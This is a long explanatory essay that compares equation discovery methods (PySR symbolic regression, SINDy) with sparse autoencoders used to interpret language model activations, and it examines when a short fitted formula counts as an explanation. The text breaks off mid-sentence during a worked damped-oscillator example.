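# Sparse models that fit without explaining, in equation discovery and in neural network interpretability

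## What do equation discovery and sparse autoencoders do?

Physicists and engineers use equation discovery to search by computer for a formula or differential equation that describes a set of measurements. The search covers the form of the formula as well as its constants. Fitting a straight line assumes that the answer is a line, whereas an equation discovery program has to determine from the data whether it is a line, a square root or a sine wave. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are used in interpretability research, the study of what trained neural networks compute and how. An SAE is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, in the hope of splitting those signals into parts that a person can recognise.

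Both methods assume that the thing under study has an accurate description with few parts, and that searching for accuracy and brevity together will find it. Researchers have tested this assumption for longer in equation discovery, where they have found short formulas that fit their data well but were wrong. That record makes equation discovery a useful comparison for SAEs, whose users mostly have no known right answer to check against.

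Scientists looked for equations by hand long before computers. Kepler, for example, searched thirty years of Tycho Brahe's observations and found that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its orbit's radius (Cranmer, 2023, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*). Programs that automate this search date from the 1970s and 1980s. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, divide today's methods into two main approaches. One builds formulas from small pieces, and the other picks a few terms from a list the researcher writes in advance.

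### Symbolic regression

*Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009) describes symbolic regression as a search for the form of a formula and its constants at the same time. In the classic version, the user supplies the measured variables, constants, and operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. The program combines these into candidate formulas, scores each one against the data, and keeps reworking the better ones.

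The computer represents each candidate formula as an expression tree, with operations at the branching points and variables and constants at the leaves. *Symbolic regression for precision LHC physics* (2024) gives the example 3.1y·(x² + 1). The top of the tree is a multiplication. Its left branch leads to another multiplication, with the leaves 3.1 and y. Its right branch leads to an addition, which joins the leaf 1 to a multiplication of x by x. The tree has four operations and five leaves, for a total of nine nodes. The node count is the usual measure of a formula's length and the default in PySR, Cranmer's open-source program, although users can give some operations more weight than others.

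There are far too many trees to try one by one, so PySR evolves them. It starts from random formulas of three nodes, such as 3.2 + x, by default in 40 separate populations of 1,000 each. It draws a few formulas at random from a population, usually picks the fittest, and copies it with a random change, or mutation, such as turning a plus sign into a minus sign or replacing a leaf with a new branch. Sometimes it instead swaps branches between two formulas, which is called crossover. Each new formula replaces the oldest in the population. Occasionally, PySR also simplifies the algebra and tunes the constants with a standard numerical optimiser. It doesn't simplify more often because a redundant expression can be one mutation away from a useful one. Cranmer's example is x·x − x·x, which equals zero but can mutate into x·x − x·y, which may fit the data.

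A long enough formula can fit even the noise in the data, so symbolic regression scores candidates on both error and length. *DeSyR* (2026), a paper on recovering formulas that solve partial differential equations, defines one formula as dominating another if neither its error nor its length is greater and at least one of them is smaller. The formulas that no other candidate dominates form a trade-off curve, or Pareto front, and each is the most accurate found at its length.

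Symbolic regression outputs this whole curve, and somebody still has to choose a point on it. Suppose the best formula with three nodes has an error of 1.0, the best with five nodes 0.5, the best with seven nodes 0.01, and the best with eleven nodes 0.0099. The eleven-node formula is the most accurate, but hardly anyone would pick it. One of PySR's selection rules scores each formula by the fall in the logarithm of the error per added node. The score is about 0.35 for going from three nodes to five, about 1.96 for going from five to seven, and 0.0025 for going from seven to eleven. The rule then takes the formula with the highest score among those whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest error on the curve, which here is the formula with seven nodes. Schmidt and Lipson had noticed the same pattern in their own curves, where accuracy jumped at some length and then improved very little as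 terms were added. Their program returned about ten equations for each physical system, and they made the final choice by reading the list.

### SINDy, or sparse regression on a fixed list

The other approach is much faster, but it gives up the open-ended search. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) introduced it in *Discovering governing equations from data* as SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). It looks for differential equations, which give each quantity's rate of change as a function of the current values of all the quantities. It builds on the observation that in many physical systems this function contains only a few of the many possible terms.

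A damped oscillator, something like a weight bouncing on a spring and slowly coming to rest, shows every step. Two numbers x and y describe its state, and they obey

x′ = −0.1x + 2y
y′ = −2x − 0.1y

where the dash means rate of change. The terms with 2 make the point (x, y) circle the origin once every 3.14 units of time. The terms with 0.1 are the damping, which takes away about 27% of the point's distance from the origin on each turn. SINDy starts without these equations and has to get them back from measurements.

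The first step is to measure the state. The *Original Paper* notebook in the documentation of PySINDy, the standard SINDy software, simulates the oscillator from x = 2, y = 0 and records its state every 0.01 time units up to time 25, which gives 2,500 pairs of x and y values.

The next step is to estimate the rates of change, which instruments seldom measure directly. The simplest estimate divides the difference between neighbouring measurements by the time between them. The first three values of x are 2.0000, 1.9976 and 1.9944, so the rate at the middle one is about (1.9944 − 2.0000)/0.02 = −0.28, which agrees with the true law to two decimals. Noise makes this estimate less accurate for real measurements. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (Li, Larrañaga and colleagues, 2026) shows why by adding a ripple of height A and frequency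 ω to the data. The ripple's height in the estimated rate is A times ω, so tiny, fast noise becomes large. Practitioners smooth the data first, or use versions of SINDy that avoid pointwise differentiation.

The third step is to write the candidate library, the list of terms that may appear in the law. For the oscillator, the library holds 21 terms, which are all the products of powers of x and y up to the fifth degree: 1, x, y, x², xy, y², x³ and so on to y⁵. The program evaluates every term at each measured state. At time 0.01, where x is 1.9976 and y is −0.0400, the row of values begins 1, 1.9976, −0.0400, 3.9904, −0.0798, 0.0016. The library grows quickly with the number of variables. Up to the fifth degree, three variables give 56 terms and ten variables give 3,003.

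Now the problem is ordinary linear regression. Write X′ for the table of estimated rates (2,500 rows, 2 columns), Θ for the table of library values (2,500 rows, 21 columns) and Ξ for the unknown coefficients (21 rows, 2 columns). SINDy solves

X′ ≈ Θ Ξ

by least squares, which means that it picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error over all 2,500 moments. Each column of Ξ is one equation, the first for x′ and the second for y′. The terms in the library may be as curved as one likes; the unknowns enter only as multipliers, and this is what makes the calculation quick.

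Least squares alone generally gives a nonzero coefficient to each of the 21 terms in both equations, for a total of 42 coefficients. The fifth step sets every coefficient whose absolute value is below a chosen threshold to zero. The sixth step solves the regression again with only the remaining terms, because the first coefficients were fitted with the deleted terms included. Brunton and colleagues repeat these two steps until the set of remaining terms stops changing, and their published code allows ten rounds.

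With a threshold of 0.05, PySINDy returns

x′ = −0.100x + 2.000y
y′ = −2.000x − 0.100y

and nothing else. In the original paper's own run on the same system the four surviving coefficients were −0.1015 and 2.0027 in the first equation and −1.9990 and −0.0994 in the second, with the other 38 at zero. When Brunton and colleagues replaced x and y in the true law by their cubes and kept the library as it was, SINDy kept only the x³ and y³ terms, with coefficients within about 2% of the right ones. They also tried the Lorenz system, a chaotic model related to convection in the atmosphere. It has three variables and seven terms on the right-hand sides. The method found those seven among the candidates up to fifth degree and got their coefficients to within 0.03%.

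These tests used clean, simulated data, a list that included the right terms, and a well-chosen threshold. A threshold above 0.1 would have removed the oscillator's damping and left a law that circles forever. Li and colleagues explain that too high a threshold can make SINDy remove real dynamics, while too low a threshold lets in extra terms that fit the noise. To choose a value, Brunton and colleagues recommend holding back some data for testing, plotting accuracy against the number of non-zero coefficients, and looking for the elbow in the curve. This is the same trade-off curve as in symbolic regression, except that it counts terms instead of nodes.

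SINDy is fast because it chooses terms from a fixed library, but this limits the equations it can find. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) contrasts it with PySR, which combines operations repeatedly and so has a far larger space of formulas to search. Given multiplication and sine, PySR can build sin(xy), while SINDy can return it only if someone has put it in the library.

### Activations, and more features than dimensions

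An SAE works on the activations of a language model. The model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers, and each layer changes the list. The numbers at a given layer are that layer's activations. Together they form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. In Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, this space has 2,304 dimensions.

Each entry in such a vector sometimes stands for one thing, especially in networks that process images, but in large language models a single neuron very often responds to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Interpretability researchers call a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", a feature. Suppose the network represents each feature by a direction in the activation space rather than by a single entry.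 The activation vector is then a sum of the directions for the features present, each multiplied by how strongly the feature applies. If the network also has more features than dimensions, it cannot give each feature its own neuron, so one would expect some neurons to respond to several features. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement superposition.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because the directions that represent features overlap slightly, reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

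Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest interesting case, three features in two dimensions. The features are represented by three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the overlap (inner product) of any two is −½. If the first feature is active with strength 0.8 and the others are absent, measuring the resulting vector along the three directions gives 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. Strengths cannot be negative in this set-up, so a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, returns exactly 0.8, 0 and 0. Three features can therefore fit into two dimensions without loss when only one is active at a time. If the first two are both active at strength 1, the same procedure returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is half their true strengths. If all three are equally active, the directions cancel and the vector is zero, so no method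 can tell this input from an empty one.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn such arrangements in training. They trained one to pass five features of differing importance through two dimensions. When features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, laid out as a pentagon. This shows that superposition happens in toy networks with sparse inputs. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, though most work on SAEs starts from it.

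### The sparse autoencoder

If a network does store its features this way, we should be able to work backwards from the activation vectors to a list of directions and a record of when each was active. An SAE tries to do this without knowing in advance what any of the features are.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its own input after passing it through an internal bottleneck. In many autoencoders the bottleneck is a short list of numbers. An SAE has a very long list, longer than the input, but allows only a few entries to differ from zero at once. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version in two lines. For an activation vector x,

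z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The first line, the encoder, subtracts a learned offset b_pre from the input, measures the result along a set of learned directions (the rows of W_enc), adds another learned offset to each measurement and replaces negative results with zero. The result is the code z, which has one number per dictionary entry, most of them zero. The second line rebuilds the input. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, a set of directions in the activation space, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of those directions weighted by the code, plus b_pre. A feature of the SAE is one dictionary direction together with the encoder's rule for when it is active. A feature may not match anything that the larger network uses, so Shi and colleagues prefer the neutral word "latent" for the entries of the code.

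Nobody tells the SAE what directions to learn. Training adjusts all of these numbers, over millions or billions of activation vectors, to make a loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the sizes of the code's entries, weighted by a constant λ. When λ is zero, the SAE can use any number of directions for each input without penalty. As λ increases, a direction must reduce the error by more for the SAE to use it.

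The penalty has a side effect that one can work out on paper. Take an input that is exactly 0.8 times a dictionary direction of length 1. If the code gives that direction the weight z, the loss is (0.8 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 0.8 − λ/2. With λ = 0.1 the best weight is 0.75, although the correct one is 0.8. The penalty is meant to settle which features are active, and it also shrinks the strength of those that are. (It is also the reason for holding dictionary directions at a fixed length. Otherwise training could halve every code and double every direction, with the same reconstruction and half the penalty.)

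Later designs make the code sparse in other ways. Gao and colleagues drop the penalty. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest entries of the code, sets the rest to zero and trains on reconstruction error alone. This allows every input the same number of features, however simple or complicated the text. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead fixes the average number of features over a batch, so some inputs can use more features than others. Another common design, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any entry below it to zero.

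Two numbers describe how a trained SAE is doing. L0 is the count of non-zero entries in the code, usually as an average over many inputs. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

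so that a perfect copy scores 1, and an SAE that outputs the average activation vector every time scores 0. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what that constant guess would give. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 directions, 32 for every dimension, with L0 between 80 and 320. At an L0 of 160, about one feature in 460 is active on a typical token. Some dictionaries are much larger. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million entries on activations from GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. At that size a new problem appears, in that many entries stop being active on any input at all. Such dead entries made up as much as 90% of the dictionary in some of their runs, and changes to the training brought the share down to 7% in the largest.

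SAE researchers plot the trade-off between L0 and explained variance, much as symbolic regression researchers plot the trade-off between length and error. Gao and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per input, by holding a separate direction for every possible activation vector. Such a dictionary would be useless despite being sparse and accurate, because it would reveal no structure.

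### How the two methods compare

*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) likens SAEs to SINDy. Both approximate a table of data by a product of two tables, one of which is mostly zeros. SINDy approximates its table of rates by Θ Ξ. For an SAE, let A be a table whose rows are activation vectors, and Z a table whose rows are their codes. Ignoring offsets, the SAE approximates A by Z D, where the rows of D are the dictionary directions. The table that is mostly zeros is Ξ in SINDy and Z in an SAE. SINDy also fixes Θ before the fit begins, whereas an SAE learns D from the data.

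| | SINDy | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| What it approximates | rates of change, from the measured state | an activation vector, from itself |
| Building blocks | library functions, fixed by the researcher | dictionary directions, learned from the data |
| Weights on them | one set for all the data | a new set for each input |
| What "sparse" counts | terms in the law | features active on one input (L0) |

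The sparse table for the oscillator is Ξ. Four of its 42 entries are non-zero, and those four apply at all 2,500 moments. A term that SINDy deletes is gone from the law. The sparse table for the SAE is Z, which gains a row with every new token. A column that is zero in one row may well be large in the next, and nearly the whole dictionary may come into use over enough text.

A sparse law is short as a whole, like the oscillator's two equations, whereas a sparse code is short only for one input at a time, and the dictionary behind it can be huge. The dictionary for Gemma-2-2B holds 73,728 directions of 2,304 numbers each, about 170 million numbers, and the encoder has as many again. The dictionary directions are also harder to interpret than the terms of an equation. A term such as x³ has a meaning before the fit starts, but a direction comes out of training as a list of numbers, and somebody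 has to look through the inputs that activate it and suggest what it stands for.

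## When does a short formula count as an explanation?

A scientist can read an x³ term in a fitted equation without knowing why it is there. Papers on equation discovery often call their results interpretable without defining the word. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, tabulated sixteen such works and found three meanings in use. Some authors mean sparsity, which requires the formula to be compact and use familiar functions. Some mean transparency, which requires that a reader can easily see how the formula behaves over a wide range of inputs. A few mean mechanism, which requires that the reader understands what the terms stand for physically.

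By Rowan and Doostan's count, all sixteen works base interpretability on sparsity, eight also on transparency, and only two on mechanism. They inferred much of this from context, since most authors don't define "interpretable", but some are explicit. Champion and colleagues, who combined SINDy with an autoencoder, described their models as "sparse and hence interpretable". Rowan and Doostan think it is a mistake to infer interpretability from sparsity.

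An equation's sparsity depends on how it is written. *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery* (2026) points out that two equivalent equations can get different sparsity scores. For example, (x + y)² counts as one term if the library contains it, but as three, x² + 2xy + y², if the library has only plain powers and products.

### Short equations without a mechanism

Rowan and Doostan argue mainly through thought experiments. In one of them, an engineer pushes on the free end of a clamped beam, records how far it moves, and gets from sparse regression

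u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

where u is the displacement, F is the force and both constants are positive. The formula is sparse, and it is also transparent. With λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 0.05, the displacement rises to 20 at a force of 20 and falls back to zero at a force of 40. Pushing harder doesn't straighten a beam, so the engineer can see that the formula fails for large forces. The engineer can also recognise the linear term as ordinary elasticity and the quadratic term as a stiffening that comes from the beam's changing shape. But someone who knows enough to read the terms in this way has learned little that is new from the fit.

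Now let F be the hours a student spends preparing for a test, and u the student's score relative to the average. It's the same short formula, but it's no longer clear what its two terms represent, or whether the fall in score beyond 20 hours is an error or real exhaustion. So the formula's earlier meaning must have come from prior knowledge about beams.

Another of their comparisons is meant to show that sparsity is sometimes no asset. Fuhg and colleagues had used a sparse neural network to find a formula for the energy stored in a rubber-like material when it deforms. The result fits on one line, but it is a logarithm of a product of powers of exponentials, with eleven fitted constants. Rowan and Doostan set it against an imaginary equation for the concentration c of a substance in a moving fluid:

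∂c/∂t + λ₁ ∂c/∂x − λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² − λ₃c + λ₄|∂c/∂x|c = 0

The concentration equation begins with the rate of change, followed by terms for the flow that carries the substance along, for diffusion and for a chemical reaction. The last term multiplies the concentration by the steepness of its slope and matches no familiar process. Although this equation is simpler, Rowan and Doostan find the energy formula more interpretable because it has a clear place in the theory of materials, relating deformation to stored energy. They would find it more interpretable even if it were an ordinary neural network with no sparsity.

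The energy example is weaker evidence than they think. An engineer knows what the formula calculates, but not why it has this form or what any of the eleven constants does. If knowing what a formula calculates were enough, any black box would be interpretable once its output had a physical name. Vinuesa and colleagues accept something close to this, since they regard a complex network as explainable if its purpose is restricted to a well-defined physical concept. It would be clearer to say that people understand the role of such a formula but not its contents. The unfamiliar term in the concentration equation is better evidence, because the equation is short and the term's meaning is still unclear.

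Based on these cases, Rowan and Doostan define a learned model as interpretable if it can be derived from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical component of a model that can be. The gravitational constant is such a component, because scientists have to measure it but know that it scales the force between two masses. The length of the formula doesn't matter under this definition. Which principles count as basic depends on the field. An engineer may take classical thermodynamics as given, while a statistical physicist derives it from deeper principles.

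Rowan and Doostan doubt that a finding can be both novel and interpretable. Researchers can guarantee an interpretable result by filling the library only with terms whose mechanisms they already know, but then the regression can only show which of those mechanisms are present. With an open library, the regression may return a new term, but nobody will be able to connect it to existing principles. Rowan and Doostan argue that anyone who can sort meaningful from meaningless terms in advance has ruled out discovery. This is their reply to readers who might object that the strange term in the concentration equation is obviously unphysical.

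Part of this disagreement is about words. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting it to existing knowledge of the subject. In their example, a symbolic regression program analyses gravitational data and returns Newton's potential with an extra term, α/r³. A physicist of Newton's time could blame the program's measure of simplicity, trust the model less, or conclude that Newtonian gravity is incomplete. The last would have been a good choice, since general relativity adds a term of this form to the effective potential of an orbiting body. So an unfamiliar term can be a real discovery long before anyone can explain it. Rowan and Doostan's doubt is about equations when they are first discovered, and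 they agree that an equation becomes interpretable once somebody derives it.

### Kepler and Newton

Kepler's laws went through this delay. Kepler inherited Tycho Brahe's observations in 1601 and, according to *Machine learning and serving of discrete field theories*, found his first two laws about five years later. A planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. By 1619 he had added the third law, which relates a planet's period to the size of its orbit. The laws were short and predicted well, but Kepler didn't know why they held. Similarly, a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can predict orbits without having learned Newton's law of force. About 70 years after the third law, Newton derived all three from his mechanics and an attraction that falls with the square of the distance.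 By Rowan and Doostan's definition, this derivation made the laws interpretable without changing the laws themselves.

A small calculation shows what Kepler was missing. With the period T in years and the distance a in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun, his third law is T² = a³. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far out as the Earth, so it should take 11.9 years to go round, and it does. The Moon's distance from the Earth is 0.00257 in the same units. For the Moon the formula gives a period of 1.1 hours, but the true figure is 27.3 days. Newton's version is

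T² = 4π²a³ / (G(m₁ + m₂))

where G is the gravitational constant and m₁ and m₂ are the two masses. The Earth and Moon together have about 1/329,000 of the Sun's mass, so the period should be √329,000, or 574, times longer than Kepler's formula gives. That comes to 27.3 days. Kepler's constant of 1 had the Sun's mass hidden inside it. Data on the planets could hardly have revealed this, because they all circle the same star.

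The same thing happens to a modern program. In *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes*, Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2023) ran symbolic regression on the planets of the solar system. The most accurate candidate was p = √(0.1319d³), where p is the period and d the distance. It matches every planet's period to within 0.7% but doesn't include mass. When they added planets of two other stars, the best formula became √(0.1319d³/m₁), where m₁ is the star's mass. They then used an automated theorem prover to compare the formulas with what follows from Newtonian axioms, such as the balance of gravitational and centrifugal force. This is close to an automated version of Rowan and Doostan's definition. Neither formula can be derived exactly, partly because both omit the planet's own mass, but on the data both stay within about 0.5% of the law that can be derived.

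Rowan and Doostan list the SINDy paper among those that compare their methods to Kepler's discoveries. That is a little unfair, because in it Brunton and colleagues use Kepler's work as an example of what to improve on. They write that his ellipses didn't explain how a planet would react to a disturbance, whereas Newton's law also works where nobody has collected data, and made it possible to land a spacecraft on the Moon. This is a reason to look for differential equations instead of curves. In *Automated adaptive inference of phenomenological dynamical models*, Daniels and Nemenman (2015) demonstrated the advantage on simulated gravity. Their program found a single set of equations of motion that covers both closed ellipses and open hyperbolas, which would otherwise need two different curves.

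Newton's law of gravitation was not derived from a deeper principle. Huygens found the idea of gravitational attraction absurd, and Newton avoided claims about what a force really was. Rowan and Doostan accept this because they think people get used to reasoning with basic principles rather than interpreting them.

### The case for short formulas

There are several good arguments for parsimony, the preference for the simplest model that describes the data. A practical one, which *AutoSINDy* (2026) notes, is that an analyst can take an equation of four or six operations and work out by hand where the system comes to rest, whether that state is stable and what the system conserves. Nobody can do this with a 274-operation model fitted to the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system, even if its predictions are acceptable.

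Another argument is that a sparse regression has less freedom to fit noise, which Rowan and Doostan don't dispute. In *Discovery of Physics From Data*, de Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2020) tested this on videos of ten balls, including a golf ball, two basketballs and four perforated plastic balls, each dropped twice from a bridge about 35 metres high. The SINDy library contained products of height and velocity up to the third degree. When they fitted each ball separately, most of the equations included a spurious dependence on height. When they required all the balls to share the same terms, only a constant and a velocity term remained, as one would expect from gravity and air resistance. They also extended the predictions to 15 seconds, though a real fall lasted roughly three. The short models remained fairly well behaved, while a deliberately overfitted model for the golf ball diverged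 after seven seconds.

But the short equations were less trustworthy than they looked. For the first drop of the blue basketball, the fit was

x″ = −6.71 + 0.15v

where x″ is the acceleration and v the velocity, negative for a falling ball. A physicist would label the constant "gravity" and the other term "drag". Yet gravity should be about −9.8, and the drag has the wrong sign, so that it pushes the ball down harder the faster it falls. Recognising a term as a known mechanism doesn't show that it describes that mechanism correctly.

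SINDy's developers also link parsimony to success on new data. Kutz and Brunton (2022), in *Parsimony as the ultimate regularizer for physics-informed machine learning*, argue that it helps models to extrapolate, and *SINDy-PI* describes parsimonious models as tending to generalise. Rowan and Doostan invoke the problem of induction, replying that past success never guarantees success on new cases, however simple the model. This is true, but it's a weak reply because the claim is about tendencies. A readable formula also helps people to see where it may go wrong. Gambhir and colleagues mention that users can see from the form of Newton's law that they should avoid applying it at distances near zero, which a less readable model would not show them.

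Searches for short formulas have recovered known laws. Desai and Strachan (2020), in *Parsimonious neural networks learn interpretable physical laws*, recovered Newton's second law from the motion of a particle. They also recovered a known rule for the melting points of materials and found new rules with a better trade-off between accuracy and length. AI Feynman, a program by Udrescu and Tegmark, recovered nearly all of a large set of textbook physics formulas. Nemenman (2020), in *AI theorist?*, attributes this to the physical intuition built into the search, such as matching units and checking for symmetries. To find the law of gravitation, the program needed the correct units of G and about a million data points, and noise of one part in ten thousand often made it fail. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) observes that the field's successes still come mostly from isolated systems with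 known equations. These recoveries show that a search can find the right law when there is a short one to find, but not how often a short formula is right when nobody knows the answer.

Rowan and Doostan's own defence of short equations is that one might someday be derived from theory, while there is little hope of deriving a large neural network. Kepler's laws helped Newton in this way, by giving him a result that his theory had to reproduce. Rowan and Doostan doubt that this benefit extends to relations that scientists measure but never derive, such as how a particular material responds to stretching.

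### Four requirements

Physics has basic principles, so physicists can test whether a formula is an explanation by trying to derive it from them. SAE researchers cannot use this test, because nobody has a comparable theory of which features a language model should contain. The following requirements need no such theory and apply to both equations and features.

1. The fit has to beat what an empty method would achieve. Gambhir and colleagues give the extreme case of a look-up table, which reproduces its training data perfectly and predicts nothing else.

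2. The model has to be unique, apart from harmless rewriting. Cornelio and colleagues note that many formulas balance accuracy and length on the same data, and that some of them contradict known theory. If two such formulas disagree about the terms, the fit gives no reason to believe either.

3. The model has to hold under new conditions. T² = a³ works for every planet of the Sun and fails for the Moon.

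4. The terms have to correspond to something that one can change with the predicted effect. Newton's formula has a term for the star's mass, and it predicts that a planet at the same distance from a star one tenth as heavy will take about 3.2 times as long to complete an orbit. Kepler's has no such term. For the study formula, a researcher could assign students different numbers of hours and see whether scores really peak at 20. A positive result wouldn't reveal the mechanism, so this asks for less than Rowan and Doostan do. In another way it asks for more, because a familiar name is not enough: the basketball's "drag" term would fail as soon as someone threw the ball downward and measured whether it sped up faster.

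## How can a search return a tidy law that is wrong?

The basketball equation was short and fitted the fall, although its drag term had the wrong sign. A search can produce errors like this in several ways. The score may not distinguish true formulas from false ones. The preference for short formulas may remove a term that matters. Noise, or a missing term in the library, may lead the program to substitute a wrong term for the right one.

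### A score that every formula passes

Schmidt and Lipson used tracking cameras to record one or two masses sliding between springs on an air track, a pendulum, and a double pendulum, in which a second pendulum hangs from the first. Their program searched the positions and velocities for conservation laws, which are formulas whose value stays constant while the system moves. After about 30 hours on 32 processor cores, it returned the formula for the double pendulum's energy. They reported that it had found such laws "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry".

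Constancy alone is a poor test of a conservation law. The formula sin²x + cos²x equals 1 for every x, and 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²) hardly changes while x is small. Schmidt and Lipson therefore scored each candidate on whether it predicts how two variables change together. For two variables x and y, the data give the ratio of their rates of change, x′/y′. Let a be the rate at which a candidate f changes with x while y stays fixed, and b the rate at which it changes with y while x stays fixed. If f is constant along the path, then ax′ + by′ = 0, so x′/y′ must equal −b/a. The score compares the measured ratio with b/a, allowing either sign. It is zero for a perfect match and negative otherwise.

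Larger systems need a further step, according to Schmidt and Lipson's supplement, because y may itself change as x changes. The supplement replaces a and b by

A = a + b·(y′/x′)
B = b + a·(x′/y′)

with both ratios in brackets taken from the data. The candidate's prediction is now B/A, and the score compares it with the measured x′/y′.

Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, proved that this comparison always succeeds. Write r for the measured ratio x′/y′. Then

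B = b + a·r
A = a + b/r
r·A = a·r + b = B
B/A = r

None of these lines depends on what f is. Take the meaningless formula x³ + 7y at a moment when x = 1, x′ = 2 and y′ = 4, so that r = 0.5. Here a = 3 and b = 7, which gives B = 8.5, A = 17 and a prediction of 0.5, exactly as measured. The measured ratio went into the prediction and came out again. (If A is zero, the prediction is undefined. This happens when the changes in x and y leave f constant, so the formula cannot even score an exact conservation law in two variables.)

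Schmidt and Lipson tried the calculation on the double pendulum's energy. All the terms with sines and velocities cancelled, leaving the measured ratio, and they took this as evidence that the score worked. Hillar and Sommer point out that any other function would have given the same result. They also computed the score for a range of candidate formulas on the published air-track data and found that it was about the same for all of them.

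A score that is the same for every formula can't guide a search, so the program must have used something else. The supplement mentions variations that flip or drop the signs of the ratios, but these don't help, because B/A equals r for every formula and any comparison of the two still gives every formula the same score. Hillar and Sommer suspect that the program used the plain ratio b/a for larger systems too. *Symbolic Regression of Implicit Equations* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2010) makes this more likely. It defines the score with the plain ratio and reports that all 20 runs on each of six systems, from a circle to a pendulum on a spring, found the right formula.

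The plain ratio does distinguish between formulas, but Hillar and Sommer argue that it does so by building in physics. Let x be a position and y its velocity, so that x′ = y. With one choice of sign, the score is perfect when

b·y′ + a·y = 0

Hamilton's equations, a standard form of classical mechanics, describe motion through an energy function H. For a unit mass, H changes with position at the rate a = −y′ and with velocity at the rate b = y. Substituting these rates into the condition gives y·y′ − y′·y = 0, so H satisfies it. With the opposite sign, applying the condition to kinetic minus potential energy gives Newton's second law, at least for simple forms of kinetic energy. Hillar and Sommer conclude that the claim to have used no prior knowledge of physics appears to be false.

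That claim is a little too strong for the simplest systems. With one position and one velocity, the first condition only requires f to stay constant along the path, and that requirement comes from calculus rather than physics. The guess also doesn't fully explain the double pendulum. The energy formula in the supplement changes with the first arm's velocity ω₁ at the rate 2ω₁ + ω₂cos(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles and ω₂ is the second arm's velocity. Hamilton's equations in the form above would require that rate to be a multiple of ω₁ alone. But people did steer the search. Schmidt and Lipson write that the program tends towards energy laws when given velocities, and towards equations of motion when also given accelerations.

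Even the corrected score cannot distinguish the energy, H, from functions of H. If f is a function g(H), such as H² or H³, then a and b are both multiplied by the same factor, g′(H), and the condition still holds. All these functions are constant as the system moves, but using H² in place of H in Hamilton's equations makes everything happen 2H times too fast. Hillar and Sommer suggest that the program settled on H because the limit on formula size favoured it. Such a limit selects the right formula only when that formula is the shortest one that satisfies the condition.

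*Science*, which had published the original paper, rejected a technical comment from Hillar and Sommer. A bibliography of genetic programming lists their four-page first version, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (Hillar and Sommer, 2009), and refers readers to a rebuttal by Schmidt from the same year. Schmidt and Lipson (2010), in their *Entry for the 2010 "Humies" Awards for Human-Competitive Results*, repeated that the program had no prior knowledge of physics. The best evidence on Schmidt and Lipson's side is that the program returned textbook laws from measured data and, in the 2010 chapter, repeatedly recovered known equations from computer-generated data. But people could recognise those laws because they already knew them. For an unfamiliar system, the published score would have given them no reason to trust the result.

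The search on the air track went wrong in another way. The program returned a conservation law even though the single mass lost a little energy to the air and the springs.

### A small term that decides the outcome

The damped oscillator makes it possible to calculate what such an omission costs. Its true law is x′ = −0.1x + 2y and y′ = −2x − 0.1y. With a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.05, SINDy deletes both damping terms and returns, to a close approximation,

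x′ = 2y
y′ = −2x

This law is even tidier, and it still explains about 99.75% of the variance in x′. On each turn, x and y are about equally large on average, and their product averages roughly zero. The two terms of x′ therefore contribute to its variance in the ratio 0.1² to 2², or 0.01 to 4, so deleting the damping loses only 0.01/4.01 of the variance. The same holds for y′.

However, this model never decays. The true amplitude falls by the factor e^(−0.1t), to 37% of its starting value by t = 10 and to 8% by the end of the data at t = 25, while the model's amplitude stays at 100%. The reason is visible in the squared distance from the origin, x² + y², which changes at the rate

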